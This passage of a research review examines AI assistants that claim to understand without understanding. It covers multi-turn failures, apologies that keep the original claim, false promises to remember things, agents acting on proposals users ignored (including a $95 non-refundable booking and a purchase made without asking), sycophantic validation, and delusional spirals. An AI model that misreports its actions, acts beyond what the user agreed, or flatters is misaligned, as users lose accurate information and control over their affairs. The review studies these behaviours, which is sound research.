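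Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average scores fell from about 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when it came in pieces over several messages. The paper's headline figure, a 39% drop, averages the proportional losses. Models that received all the pieces at once in a list kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Two messages were enough to produce the effect in the two models that Laban and Hayashi tested for this.

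The models could often still do the tasks, and their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi attribute this partly to models giving complete answers too soon, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relying on those answers.

In a further experiment, the simulated user revealed all the pieces one by one, then repeated them together in a final message. GPT-4o then succeeded 76.6% of the time, compared with 90.9% when it received the list without any earlier conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 66.5% and 84.4%. The final message contained every fact, so the earlier conversation must have caused the lower scores.

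The model's own earlier replies appear to be part of the problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that performance partly recovers when researchers delete those replies from the conversation. It describes cases in which a detail the model had invented carried through several later turns and led to a wrong answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also treat the drop in performance as a failure of interaction rather than ability. They reduced it by rewriting users' vague messages as explicit instructions before the model answered.

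Most later messages in these experiments added information rather than contradicting something the model had said, so the results support the idea of early commitment but don't show what happens after a model says "I understand". The models in Laban and Hayashi's study are also old. In *ToolTurns* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, a much smaller drop. But those follow-ups were new requests that depended on the conversation, not missing parts of the first request. The judge also didn't have the results of earlier tool use, which may have distorted the comparison.

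### Apologies that leave the answer unchanged

A model should normally accept users' clarifications of what they meant, because they know their own intentions best. But users who dispute a fact may be wrong, so the model may be right to keep its answer. If it apologizes while doing so, the apology can suggest that it has accepted the correction.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions, then challenged the answers with prepared objections such as "That's completely false." About a third of the 32,340 replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of the apologetic replies kept the original claim. For instance, a model could apologise and then repeat that the capital of the United Kingdom is London.

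Models softened, dropped or replaced their claim in 41.3% of replies with an apology and 31.9% of those without. A user who took an apology to mean the model had changed its claim would still have been wrong more often than right. Apologies depended more on how forcefully the user objected, appearing in 22.5% of replies after mild challenges and 42.4% after strong ones.

Alnasser and colleagues raised the same objections whether or not an answer was correct. On factual questions, about 96% of first answers were correct, so models were usually right to keep their claims, and the misleading part of their replies was the apology. For advice and explanations, there was no equivalent check of whether the original answer was sound.

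The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether a claim has changed. Two human annotators agreed closely on which replies contained an apology (kappa = 0.91), but much less on what had happened to the claim (kappa = 0.54).

### Promises about later work

A model can also acknowledge a correction that applies to future work, such as a request to use British spelling from now on. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow such corrections in later tasks. They went through 32 long records of real work with agents and collected cases where an agent had gone against a user's correction. They built 19 new tasks from these cases and gave the tasks to six models. The tasks included 29 checks for things such as cleaning up temporary files.

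The agents passed 31.6% of the checks without any record of the corrections, and 42.5% with Mem0, a system that stores past exchanges and retrieves those that seem relevant. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents all the users' rules directly, the pass rate was still only 55.0%. Failing to retrieve a correction therefore explains only part of the problem.

Zhou and colleagues observed that agents sometimes acknowledged the correction, or repeated the rule in their plan, and then broke it, but they did not count how often. A paraphrase is therefore limited evidence too, since an agent can restate a rule accurately and still not follow it. The failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose their tasks partly from corrections that users had to repeat.

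Sometimes the assistant has no means of keeping its promise, since many assistants store nothing between conversations unless the developer has given them a memory tool. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests for later action, such as remembering an allergy for next time. Four small open models were tested with no tools and no information about what they could do after the conversation. In 45.9% of cases, they made a promise they could not keep or falsely claimed to have done something. The failure rate was highest, at 82%, for requests to remember something.

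GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model, failed in only 4.4% of cases. It usually avoided failure by explaining what it couldn't do. This figure should be treated with some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. It also labeled too many replies as empty promises. After checking its labels against human ones, Tang and colleagues estimated the small models' failure rate to be at least 31.5%.

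A memory tool didn't entirely solve the problem, because the small models still said in 10.4% of their replies that they had saved a preference when they hadn't called the tool. Such promises were rare in older chat logs, where few users asked for anything to happen later.

Limited memory can also keep a model's admission of fault from affecting later conversations. For *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), researchers objected to harmful replies from four models that seldom refused a request. The models acknowledged the harm in all 6,377 corrected conversations. When the researchers sent the original requests again in new conversations, on the same day and a week later, the models complied at least 99% of the time, as before. Nothing had carried over from the corrected conversations, so each acknowledgment could apply only to the conversation in which it was made.

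A promise can be uninformative even when the model usually keeps it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers asked agents to state their commitment to a set of rules, then pressured them to break those rules. A judge rated the stated commitment at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, but the agents broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. They had promised just as firmly in those runs as in the others, so the promise didn't help predict which runs would fail (a likelihood ratio of 1).

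### Treating silence as agreement

An assistant can also act on an agreement that the user never made. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this for personal agents, which are assistants that remember past conversations and can send messages, make bookings or buy things. The test has 160 scenarios and 800 test instances, and its tools are simulated so that no agent could do real harm.

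In one scenario, the user mentions an invitation to a studio open house. The agent offers to accept it and adds that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user replies, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." In another, the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, the user mentions that a colleague has invited them to birthday drinks and that they are free that evening. The agent should accept the invitation in the first version and ask the user in the second.

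Chen and colleagues gave an agent credit only if it got both versions right. Otherwise, an agent that always acted or always asked would have been right half the time without noticing any difference between the versions. They tested each of four models with no memory, with the full conversation history, and with each of four memory systems.

| Model | No memory | Full history | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
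|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

No agent scored above 0.23, while tossing a coin each time to decide whether to act or ask would score about 0.25. The agents scored below that mainly because they tended to do the same thing whether or not the user had accepted. Qwen scored 0.10 without memory, which must reflect chance variation in its replies, since an agent without memory cannot tell whether the user had accepted. With the full history it scored 0.14, which is hardly better.

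Models scored low even with the full history, so forgetting is not the main explanation. In that condition, 71% of the errors occurred in cases where a separate check could determine from the record whether the user had accepted the proposal.

Chen and colleagues use "false common ground" for the share of ignored proposals that an agent carries out anyway. Storing more information could raise this share. When they added the text of the agent's proposals to what Mem0 had stored, without recording how the user had responded, Qwen's rate rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The rate rose in all eight combinations of model and memory system that they tested this way. When they also recorded whether the user had accepted, Qwen's rate fell to 0.29. They later built a remedy, the Grounding Layer, around that record.

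In one case, an agent had proposed booking campsites automatically as they became available, and the user had ignored the idea. Later, a booking came up that required a non-refundable $95 deposit. Three of the models asked the user first when they had the original memories from MemOS, but all three made the booking when the proposal was added to memory.

Memory systems can also record an agent's suggestion as the user's own preference. In another case, an agent suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired. LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without asking. Chen and colleagues found the same error in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the ignored proposals these agents kept in memory, 86% to 100% were stored as confirmed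 information or facts about the user.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem in summaries of ambiguous conversations. Of these summaries, 62.5% presented an open question as settled. When a model later works from such a summary, nothing in it indicates that the user never decided.

These agents treat a lack of objection as acceptance, much as in Stalnaker's early rule. But the user with the stained jeans may have disliked the proposal or not noticed it.

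Chen and colleagues found that an agent's own proposal influenced its later behaviour without the user's agreement. The user's later request might also have prompted the action, since someone who mentions an invitation and a free evening may well want the assistant to accept. To control for this, they tested a version of each history in which the agent never made the proposal. With the full history available, the models were between 23 and 44 percentage points more likely to take the proposed action when the user had ignored the proposal than when there had been none.

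The four models tested were all small or inexpensive versions, so stronger ones may do better. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's correct answers in 88% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether an agent may act first if it says what it has assumed. When Chen and colleagues allowed this, the score for Hermes running on Qwen rose from 0.21 to 0.37, but scores for the other three combinations of agent and model barely changed.

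Real users also seldom accept or ignore a proposal so clearly. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals by assistants in WildChat, the public collection of chats that Shaikh and colleagues used. Users explicitly accepted only 7.3%, went along with another 41.3% without saying so, and did not respond to 24.3%. An agent that waited for an explicit yes would often ask about things the user was already happy with.

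An agent therefore has to tell tacit agreement from no agreement. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Flash histories of both kinds. It acted without asking 31% of the time, whether users had tacitly gone along with a proposal or ignored it.

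## Where do the phrases come from?

Designers wrote "I see" into computer programs decades before language models existed. Language models learn the phrase from the human conversations in their training text. Later training changes how often and when they use it, but the best experiment on this covers only two small models, and the rate rose in one and fell in the other.

### Acknowledgments written by hand

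The best-known early case is ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its designer, Joseph Weizenbaum, described it in *ELIZA* (1966). The program searched each message for keywords and applied a template attached to the highest-ranked one. A template could turn any sentence beginning "I am" into "How long have you been", followed by the rest of the sentence. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who understands only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" but can still reply "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

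If a message contained no keyword, ELIZA either returned to something the user had said earlier or printed a stock remark. Weizenbaum's examples of these remarks include "Please go on", "That's very interesting" and "I see". A user who knew the rules would therefore have taken "I see" as evidence that ELIZA had found nothing in their message to work with.

Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He said a useful system would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that people could supply what it was missing. He thought the real test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told, since keeping a conversation going proved little.

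ELIZA seemed to understand in large part because users read understanding into its replies. If a patient describes a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking and isn't ignorant about boats. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes a later interview in which Weizenbaum said he had chosen therapy because it made an "illusion of mutual understanding" easy to create. He added that people also give suitable replies to things they haven't fully understood, much as Garfinkel had observed.

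Designers were still writing acknowledgments by hand in 2020. A university team built the chatbot Gunrock 2.0 for the Alexa Prize, a competition in which owners of Amazon's smart speakers talk to the entries. In *Gunrock 2.0*, Liang, Chau and colleagues (2020) reasoned that people expect a sign that they have been understood, and since a smart speaker can't nod, the bot had to give that sign in words.

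They preferred paraphrases to a plain "Okay!" because a paraphrase "implies fuller understanding". If a user said "I like to dance", the bot would parse the sentence, swap the pronouns, reorder the words and reply "Ok, you like to dance." It handled questions it couldn't answer in the same way, responding to "What is my mother's name?" with "I don't know what your mother's name is." These replies showed that the speech recognizer had recognized the words, but otherwise they resemble the repetitions that Sacks regarded as mere claims to understand.

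Some of Gunrock's friendliest lines hid technical failures. If part of the system crashed after a user said they liked something, the bot would say "Awesome, I like that too." When a poor connection kept the user's words from reaching the bot, it said "Thanks for sharing, Your thoughts are really interesting" before asking the user to repeat them.

A later text chatbot, described in *Dialoging Resonance* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), reused much of Gunrock. It first tried to write a response with a neural model, then looked for a template that suited the question or a common type of reply. If neither was available, it said "I see" or "Gotcha". In one sample conversation, the bot asks a participant whether they ever feel down during the quarantine. The participant answers "yes, a lot of the time", and the bot replies "Gotcha" and asks about social distancing.

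### What models learn from human text

A language model can learn to acknowledge people without a list of stock remarks, because its pretraining text includes many conversations in which people acknowledge each other. The clearest evidence that pretraining is enough comes from *Grounding Gaps*, in which Shaikh and colleagues tested Llama 7B, a small open model not yet trained to follow instructions, on emotional-support conversations. It replied with only an acknowledgment in 15.28% of turns, compared with 12.89% for the human supporters.

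The untrained model was continuing a conversation that included the supporter's earlier messages, so it may have copied some acknowledgments from them. Even so, the result shows that a model can write "I see" without instruction training or human raters. Supervised fine-tuning then raised Llama's rate only slightly, to 16.73%.

OpenAI's chat models had rates of about 1% on the same conversations, so something in their training probably discouraged stand-alone acknowledgments. Because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, Shaikh and colleagues looked for causes in open models.

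### What preference training changed

They began with Mistral 7B and followed a published recipe for turning it into an assistant. First they fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, and saved ten copies of the model at even intervals. Each copy then wrote the supporter's messages in the emotional-support conversations, as GPT-3.5 had done. More fine-tuning did not detectably change how well the model's choice of when to acknowledge or ask a question matched the human supporter's.

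Next they took the copy that agreed best with people and trained it further with direct preference optimization. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection in which an AI model rated the answers. They again saved ten copies and ran the same test on each.

This time agreement fell as training went on. For acknowledgments, the correlation between the number of training steps and kappa was −0.89, where −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling line. For clarifying questions it was −0.78 and for follow-up questions −0.70. A correlation measures how regular a decline is, not how large. The size of the change appears in the comparison of finished models below, which also includes a set of Llama models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. (PPO is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

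| Writer of the supporter's messages | Acknowledgments | Agreement on their placement (kappa) | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 12.9% | – | 27.9% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 12.1% | 0.27 | 20.0% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned, then direct preference optimization | 19.1% | 0.19 | 16.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 16.7% | 0.29 | 15.2% |
| Llama, fine-tuned, then direct preference optimization | 16.1% | 0.18 | 11.2% |
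| Llama, fine-tuned, then PPO | 14.1% | 0.20 | 12.1% |

After preference training, Mistral acknowledged more and asked fewer follow-up questions. The published rates and kappas also imply where the extra acknowledgments went. Before preference training, chance agreement between Mistral and the human supporter was 0.781, so a kappa of 0.269 means that they actually agreed on this proportion of turns:

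0.781 + 0.269 × (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.840

Their rate of agreement implies that the model and the human supporter both acknowledged in about 4.5% of turns. For the preference-trained model, the figure is about 5.1%. Turns where the model acknowledged but the human supporter did something else rose much more, from about 7.6% to 14.0%, and account for nearly all of the increase in acknowledgments.

These extra acknowledgments weren't necessarily mistakes, since the two counsellors agreed with each other only about as well as Mistral agreed with the human supporter before preference training.

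The experiment has other limits. The margins of error for Mistral's two kappas overlap widely, so the steady decline across saved copies is better evidence than the difference between the finished models. Shaikh and colleagues also chose the starting copy because it had scored well. If that score was partly luck, the next would tend to be lower, which could explain some of the initial drop but not a continuing decline. The count also covers only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, so the experiment can't show whether preference training adds "I understand" to the start of longer answers.

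The Llama results don't support the idea that preference training makes models acknowledge more. Acknowledgments fell slightly after direct preference optimization and somewhat further, by 16%, after PPO. Averaged over acknowledgments, follow-up questions and clarifying questions, the rates fell by 12.1% after direct preference optimization and 7.0% after PPO. The PPO average includes a 20% fall in follow-up questions and a 15% rise in clarifying questions, which started from a very low base.

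*Grounding Gaps* concludes that preference optimization reduces these acts whatever the model or algorithm, but in its own figures for Mistral, the three rates combined rose from 32.6% of turns to 36.0%. In every comparison, models did ask fewer follow-up questions and agree less with people about when to acknowledge, clarify or follow up. The Mistral and Llama models differed in both their starting point and their preference data, so the experiments can't show why acknowledgments rose in one and fell in the other.

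### What raters reward

If preference training reduces questions, the ratings may be the reason. Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for answers that contained at least one question, and found that 13.77% of preferred answers did, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. The collection is large enough that this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A model trained on these pairs would learn that answers with questions tend to lose. But the search didn't separate clarifying questions from a closing "Would you like to know more?", and the rater may have rejected the answers for reasons other than their questions. For example, a weak answer might include a question because it has little other content.

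Evidence that people prefer agreement, the other half of the pattern, goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The paper described pairs of answers by features such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's views. It then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred in HH-RLHF, a collection of human ratings from Anthropic. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of preference. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so when the user was wrong, the ratings favored both agreeing with the user and telling the truth.

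Newer work suggests that the pull towards agreement is weaker and less uniform than this implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers from three collections of human ratings. The seven-step scale ran from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. They then compared each preferred answer with the alternative.

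| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. Much of the remaining preference for agreement is also harmless, because raters often favoured agreement when the user's claim was correct. Cases where the user was wrong are more troubling, and their results vary between collections. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. It was +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

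Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the ratings weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. They also warn that a model trained on many correct claims may learn that agreement is generally rewarded, and then agree with incorrect claims too.

None of these analyses counted phrases such as "I understand" in preferred and rejected answers. An answer can open with "I see what you mean" and then disagree, or it can endorse a false claim without any acknowledgment. The preference data make it plausible that raters reward such phrases, but there is no direct measurement of this.

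AI judges may add their own pressure. Developers often give a judge a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The request didn't mention agreement, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers to users that "validate their views" and marked down answers that challenged them. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

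They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, against 20 such rubrics and against 20 others that rewarded the opposite values. In this method, the model writes several replies to the same request, the judge scores them, and training favours replies that beat the group's average:

advantage = (reply's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a judge's slight preferences matter. Suppose four replies are equally good, but the judge gives one an extra 0.2 points for a warm opening, so the scores are 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.2. The average is 7.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, which gives the warm reply an advantage of about 1.7. A lead of two whole points would have given it the same advantage. When replies differ little in substance, training can therefore strongly reinforce a minor difference in manner.

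The effect was nevertheless small. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the supportive rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for those trained on a neutral one. The gap between supportive and opposite rubrics grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points at the end, and the supportive rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked those values from about 3,600 because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they chose 20 values at random, the supportive rubrics increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach agreement, but it doesn't show that commercial rubrics generally do.

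### Judging one reply at a time

Shaikh and colleagues suggest that raters might undervalue questions because they usually judge the next reply before anyone has tried to use it. Raters can agree on whether the reply is clear and relevant, but their scores don't reflect a misunderstanding that would surface two messages later.

Some invented numbers show how this could discourage questions. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the model's best guess is right 70% of the time. A rater who didn't write the request can't tell which meaning its author intended, so they give any plausible full answer 8 out of 10. They give a clarifying question 5 because it leaves the task undone, so training on these scores favours guessing, even though the guess is wrong 30% of the time.

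Now suppose the person who made the request scores the whole conversation. They give 10 if the first answer was what they wanted and 4 if they had to correct it, so guessing earns this on average:

0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 4 = 8.2

If the model asks first and then answers correctly, they give it 9, taking off a point for the delay. Asking is now the better policy, although the model's ability to guess hasn't changed.

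The same logic applies to an opening "Got it". A rater who sees only that reply may find the phrase pleasant. If later turns showed that the assistant had misunderstood, the rater might give the reply a lower score for claiming to understand.

This is a reasonable argument, and the drop in follow-up questions after preference training is consistent with it. But Shaikh and colleagues did not train one model on single replies and another on whole conversations, so their experiments don't isolate the cause. They make the argument in their discussion and recommend reward models that take several turns into account.

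### Accepting what the user takes for granted

A different explanation begins with ordinary cooperation between speakers. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", most listeners who didn't know about the sister accept that the colleague has one. Linguists call this accommodation, meaning that the listener accepts what the speaker has presupposed as part of their common ground. It saves time and is harmless when the speaker is well placed to know. It is a poor response to "Which vitamin will cure my flu?", because the question presupposes that a vitamin will.

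Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky proposed in 2026 that language models accommodate by default, even where they should object. On this view, a model can let a false or unclear assumption pass without any wish to please. It does what cooperative listeners in its training text usually did, but lacks the wariness that makes people query an odd remark.

*Grounding Gaps* contains examples that fit. A student tells an English teacher about leading the class and compares the role to being a president or mayor. The teacher checks the meaning by asking "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 replies "That's great to hear!" and talks about the responsibility of leading a class. In another conversation, someone seeking support writes that they were "cheated on severally". The human supporter restates this and asks whether it is right, while GPT-3.5 says it is sorry to hear about such a difficult experience.

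Shaikh and colleagues sampled 160 turns of emotional support in which the human had given an acknowledgment or asked a question and GPT-3.5 had done neither. They could classify 132 of them. In 22 of those, the person had asked for clarification, so the model went along with something a person thought worth checking. This doesn't show that the model was being accommodating, since it would behave the same way if it had learned to avoid questions because raters disliked them.

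Models also vary too much for accommodation to be an unavoidable result of learning from human text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited them to endorse a doubtful claim. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The rate also varied with the user's attitude, averaging 34.2% across the models when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A listener who simply took the speaker's assumptions for granted would have less reason to respond to that difference. However, these messages often stated the doubtful claim openly, so they only indirectly test how models treat presuppositions.

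Accommodation better explains why the model doesn't ask a question than why it writes "I understand", because listeners usually accept an assumption without saying so. Explaining the phrase requires one of the other causes, the simplest being that people in the training text often wrote it at such moments.

### Copying earlier replies

A model's earlier replies in a conversation are part of the text it continues. If its last three messages were brief acknowledgments, a fourth is likely. This could turn an occasional "Got it" into a habit within a single conversation.

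In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio exchange between the pilot of a small Cessna and the controllers on a flight around San Francisco Bay. They gave nine models the pilot's 36 messages, one at a time, and had each model answer as the controller. In one condition, the model saw its own earlier replies. In the other, the researchers replaced those replies with the real controller's.

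Ghazanfari and colleagues also tried five sets of instructions, from a simple description of the role to a long list of rules, prohibitions and examples. With the longest set, models that saw their own earlier replies increasingly answered just "Roger", even when the pilot needed a clearance. In their example, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row. The third time, it should have ended radar service and passed the pilot on to the controller at Hayward. When it saw the real controller's earlier messages instead of its own, it handled that turn correctly and gave the right radio frequency.

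The scores follow the same pattern. Ghazanfari and colleagues measured how closely each reply matched the real controller's wording and word order, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the longest instructions and a sample transcript from another flight, all nine models scored higher when given the real history than when given their own, with an average of 0.224 compared with 0.159. With the simplest instructions, both kinds of history gave a score of 0.244.

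Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that each "Roger" made the next one more likely. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the falling scores and the worked example, and their main results include no count of how often one bare acknowledgment followed another. Besides lacking empty replies, the real history contained correct instructions and frequencies, which could have helped the model directly. A cleaner test would remove only the acknowledgments, or insert a few into an otherwise sound conversation.

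Something also has to start the loop. Here it was probably the long list of restrictions, which seems to have kept the models from committing to an instruction. Models given lighter instructions also saw their own replies but didn't deteriorate. Copying can therefore explain why a phrase recurs within a conversation, as "wow, that's interesting" did for the students who talked to the voice interviewer, but not why it first appeared.

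The recorded pilot also couldn't object. A live pilot who heard "Roger" instead of a clearance would have asked again, and the model would then have continued from text that included the request.

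## Is unearned acknowledgment a kind of sycophancy?

The evidence fits better with treating an assistant's saying "I understand" without having understood as a separate fault than as a form of sycophancy. The two are similar in that both can please the user without being earned, but most definitions of sycophancy concern how a model treats the user's opinions or character, and "I understand" evaluates neither. The phrase becomes sycophantic when it replaces a correction or question that the user needed, or when the assistant words it as agreement.

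### What researchers count as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers were using "sycophancy" for very different behaviours. It sorted these by whether they target the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or work through tone, framing or omission. The table gives the number of papers that covered each kind, and some covered several.

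| Target | Explicit form | Papers | Implicit form | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error | 44 | Carries on without correcting a false premise | 11 |
| An opinion or value | Adopts or endorses the user's view | 30 | Frames or selects evidence to favour it | 16 |
| The user's traits | Praises their ability, character or work | 12 | Defers to them or lowers standards | 1 |
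| The user's emotions | Endorses feelings whether or not they are warranted | 11 | Puts comfort ahead of unwelcome feedback | 5 |

Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who praises powerful people insincerely for personal gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped motive from the definition because they usually can't observe what a model intends. An empty "I understand" could therefore count as sycophancy even if nothing in the model aims to please.

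Unearned acknowledgment doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight categories, however, because it describes the assistant's own comprehension. The closest category is failing to correct a false premise. If someone asks which vitamin will cure their flu, and the assistant says "Got it" and recommends one, the reply is equally sycophantic under this taxonomy with or without the "Got it".

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The researchers rated abandoning a correct answer after the user objects as the most sycophantic. Behaviours that favoured the user's position averaged about 1.2, whether explicit or implicit. Explicit behaviours directed at the user as a person, such as unwarranted praise (1.74), averaged 1.15, while implicit ones, such as language that conveys deference (0.21), averaged only 0.14.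 None of the 24 behaviours was a claim to have understood, but an empty "I understand" most closely resembles the implicit, personal kind, so these researchers might well have rated it near neutral.

They would probably have disagreed about it too. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.184, which means that only about 18% of the variation in ratings came from consistent differences between the behaviours. The average across all 106 was far more reliable, at 0.96, but this follows from the number of raters:

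(106 × 0.184) / (1 + 105 × 0.184) ≈ 0.96

Tests of sycophancy differ just as much. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models give way to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures how models respond to people seeking advice.

### Four things a reply can convey

The question is difficult partly because a short phrase can convey several things at once. Suppose a manager writes to an assistant, "We missed the deadline because Sam was slow, so I'm taking him off the project." Each of these replies conveys something different.

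| What it conveys | Reply |
|---|---|
| I heard you | "Noted. Sam is coming off the project." |
| I grasp what you mean | "You think someone faster would have finished on time." |
| You are right | "Yes, that's the right decision." |
| You are admirable | "You obviously hold yourself to high standards." |

The paraphrase is better evidence of understanding than "Noted", but it doesn't show whether the assistant agrees, since the assistant could continue, "but the brief arrived two weeks late." The approving reply might come from an assistant that had misread "off the project" as a week's leave. An assistant that gives the compliment could still go on to advise keeping Sam. These signals aren't fully separate, because showing that you understand a message also shows that you received it.

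There is some evidence that models also separate sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise internally. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers could increase or decrease each one independently.

An assistant that says "I understand" claims to grasp what someone means, but people can easily hear more in it. "I understand why you'd do that" sounds close to approval. Even if the assistant says only "I understand," the manager may take the lack of an objection for agreement.

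### The case for calling it sycophancy

Empty acknowledgments are more central examples of sycophancy under a broader definition. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people want to maintain in front of others. A model can preserve face by affirming that image or by avoiding anything that challenges it. On this view, "Got it" preserves face better than a clarifying question, which may imply that the user was unclear.

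For each behaviour, the ELEPHANT benchmark subtracts the rate in human replies from the rate in a model's replies to the same messages. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, 11 models differed from people as follows.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

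In one example, a married woman with a baby asks how to be more confident when making friends. A person suggests joining a group for mothers. DeepSeek's model begins by saying that it wants to validate her feelings and that they are completely normal.

That reply may be welcome, and Cheng and colleagues accept that validation is sometimes appropriate, so they also tested cases where it was more likely to mislead. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, models preserved the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than people did. When users stated a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", models failed to challenge it in 86% of cases.

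Another test used 1,591 disputes, each told once from each side. In 48% of them, models told both parties they were not in the wrong. Models applying a consistent moral standard should have favoured one side, so this is good evidence that they were siding with whoever was speaking. But GPT-4o wrote the second version of each story and may have made the wrongdoer's conduct look better than it was.

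Accepting a user's framing is the behaviour most relevant to acknowledgment. If a user says their partner doesn't care, an assistant that replies "I see" instead of asking whether that's true misses a chance to find out. But people also accepted the framing in 60% of the advice requests, so accepting it is often ordinary cooperation.

An assistant may validate a user because it has misunderstood what they want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers about personal dilemmas, appearing in 28% of GPT-4o's answers about the Reddit posts and 27% of Gemini's. Yet in a separate study, people wanted objective information more often when they put a question to an AI than when they put it to another person.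 An assistant that replies "I understand how hard this is" to someone who wants a verdict has misread the request while claiming to understand it.

Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to locate these assumptions in models' internal activity, then altered that activity. This changed how sycophantic the replies were, which suggests that the assumptions help to cause the behaviour. The effects were mostly in the predicted direction, but altering the activity linked to the assumption that a user wanted objectivity had the opposite effect.

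### Reflective summaries in delusional conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, went further and classed one sign of understanding as sycophancy. In a delusional spiral, a false belief grows over many exchanges, often with the chatbot's encouragement. The study examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some of them came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious.

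A Gemini model labelled the messages using 28 codes, six of which covered sycophancy, and the researchers checked a small sample of the labels by hand. The code for a reflective summary applied when the chatbot restated the user's message to show understanding.

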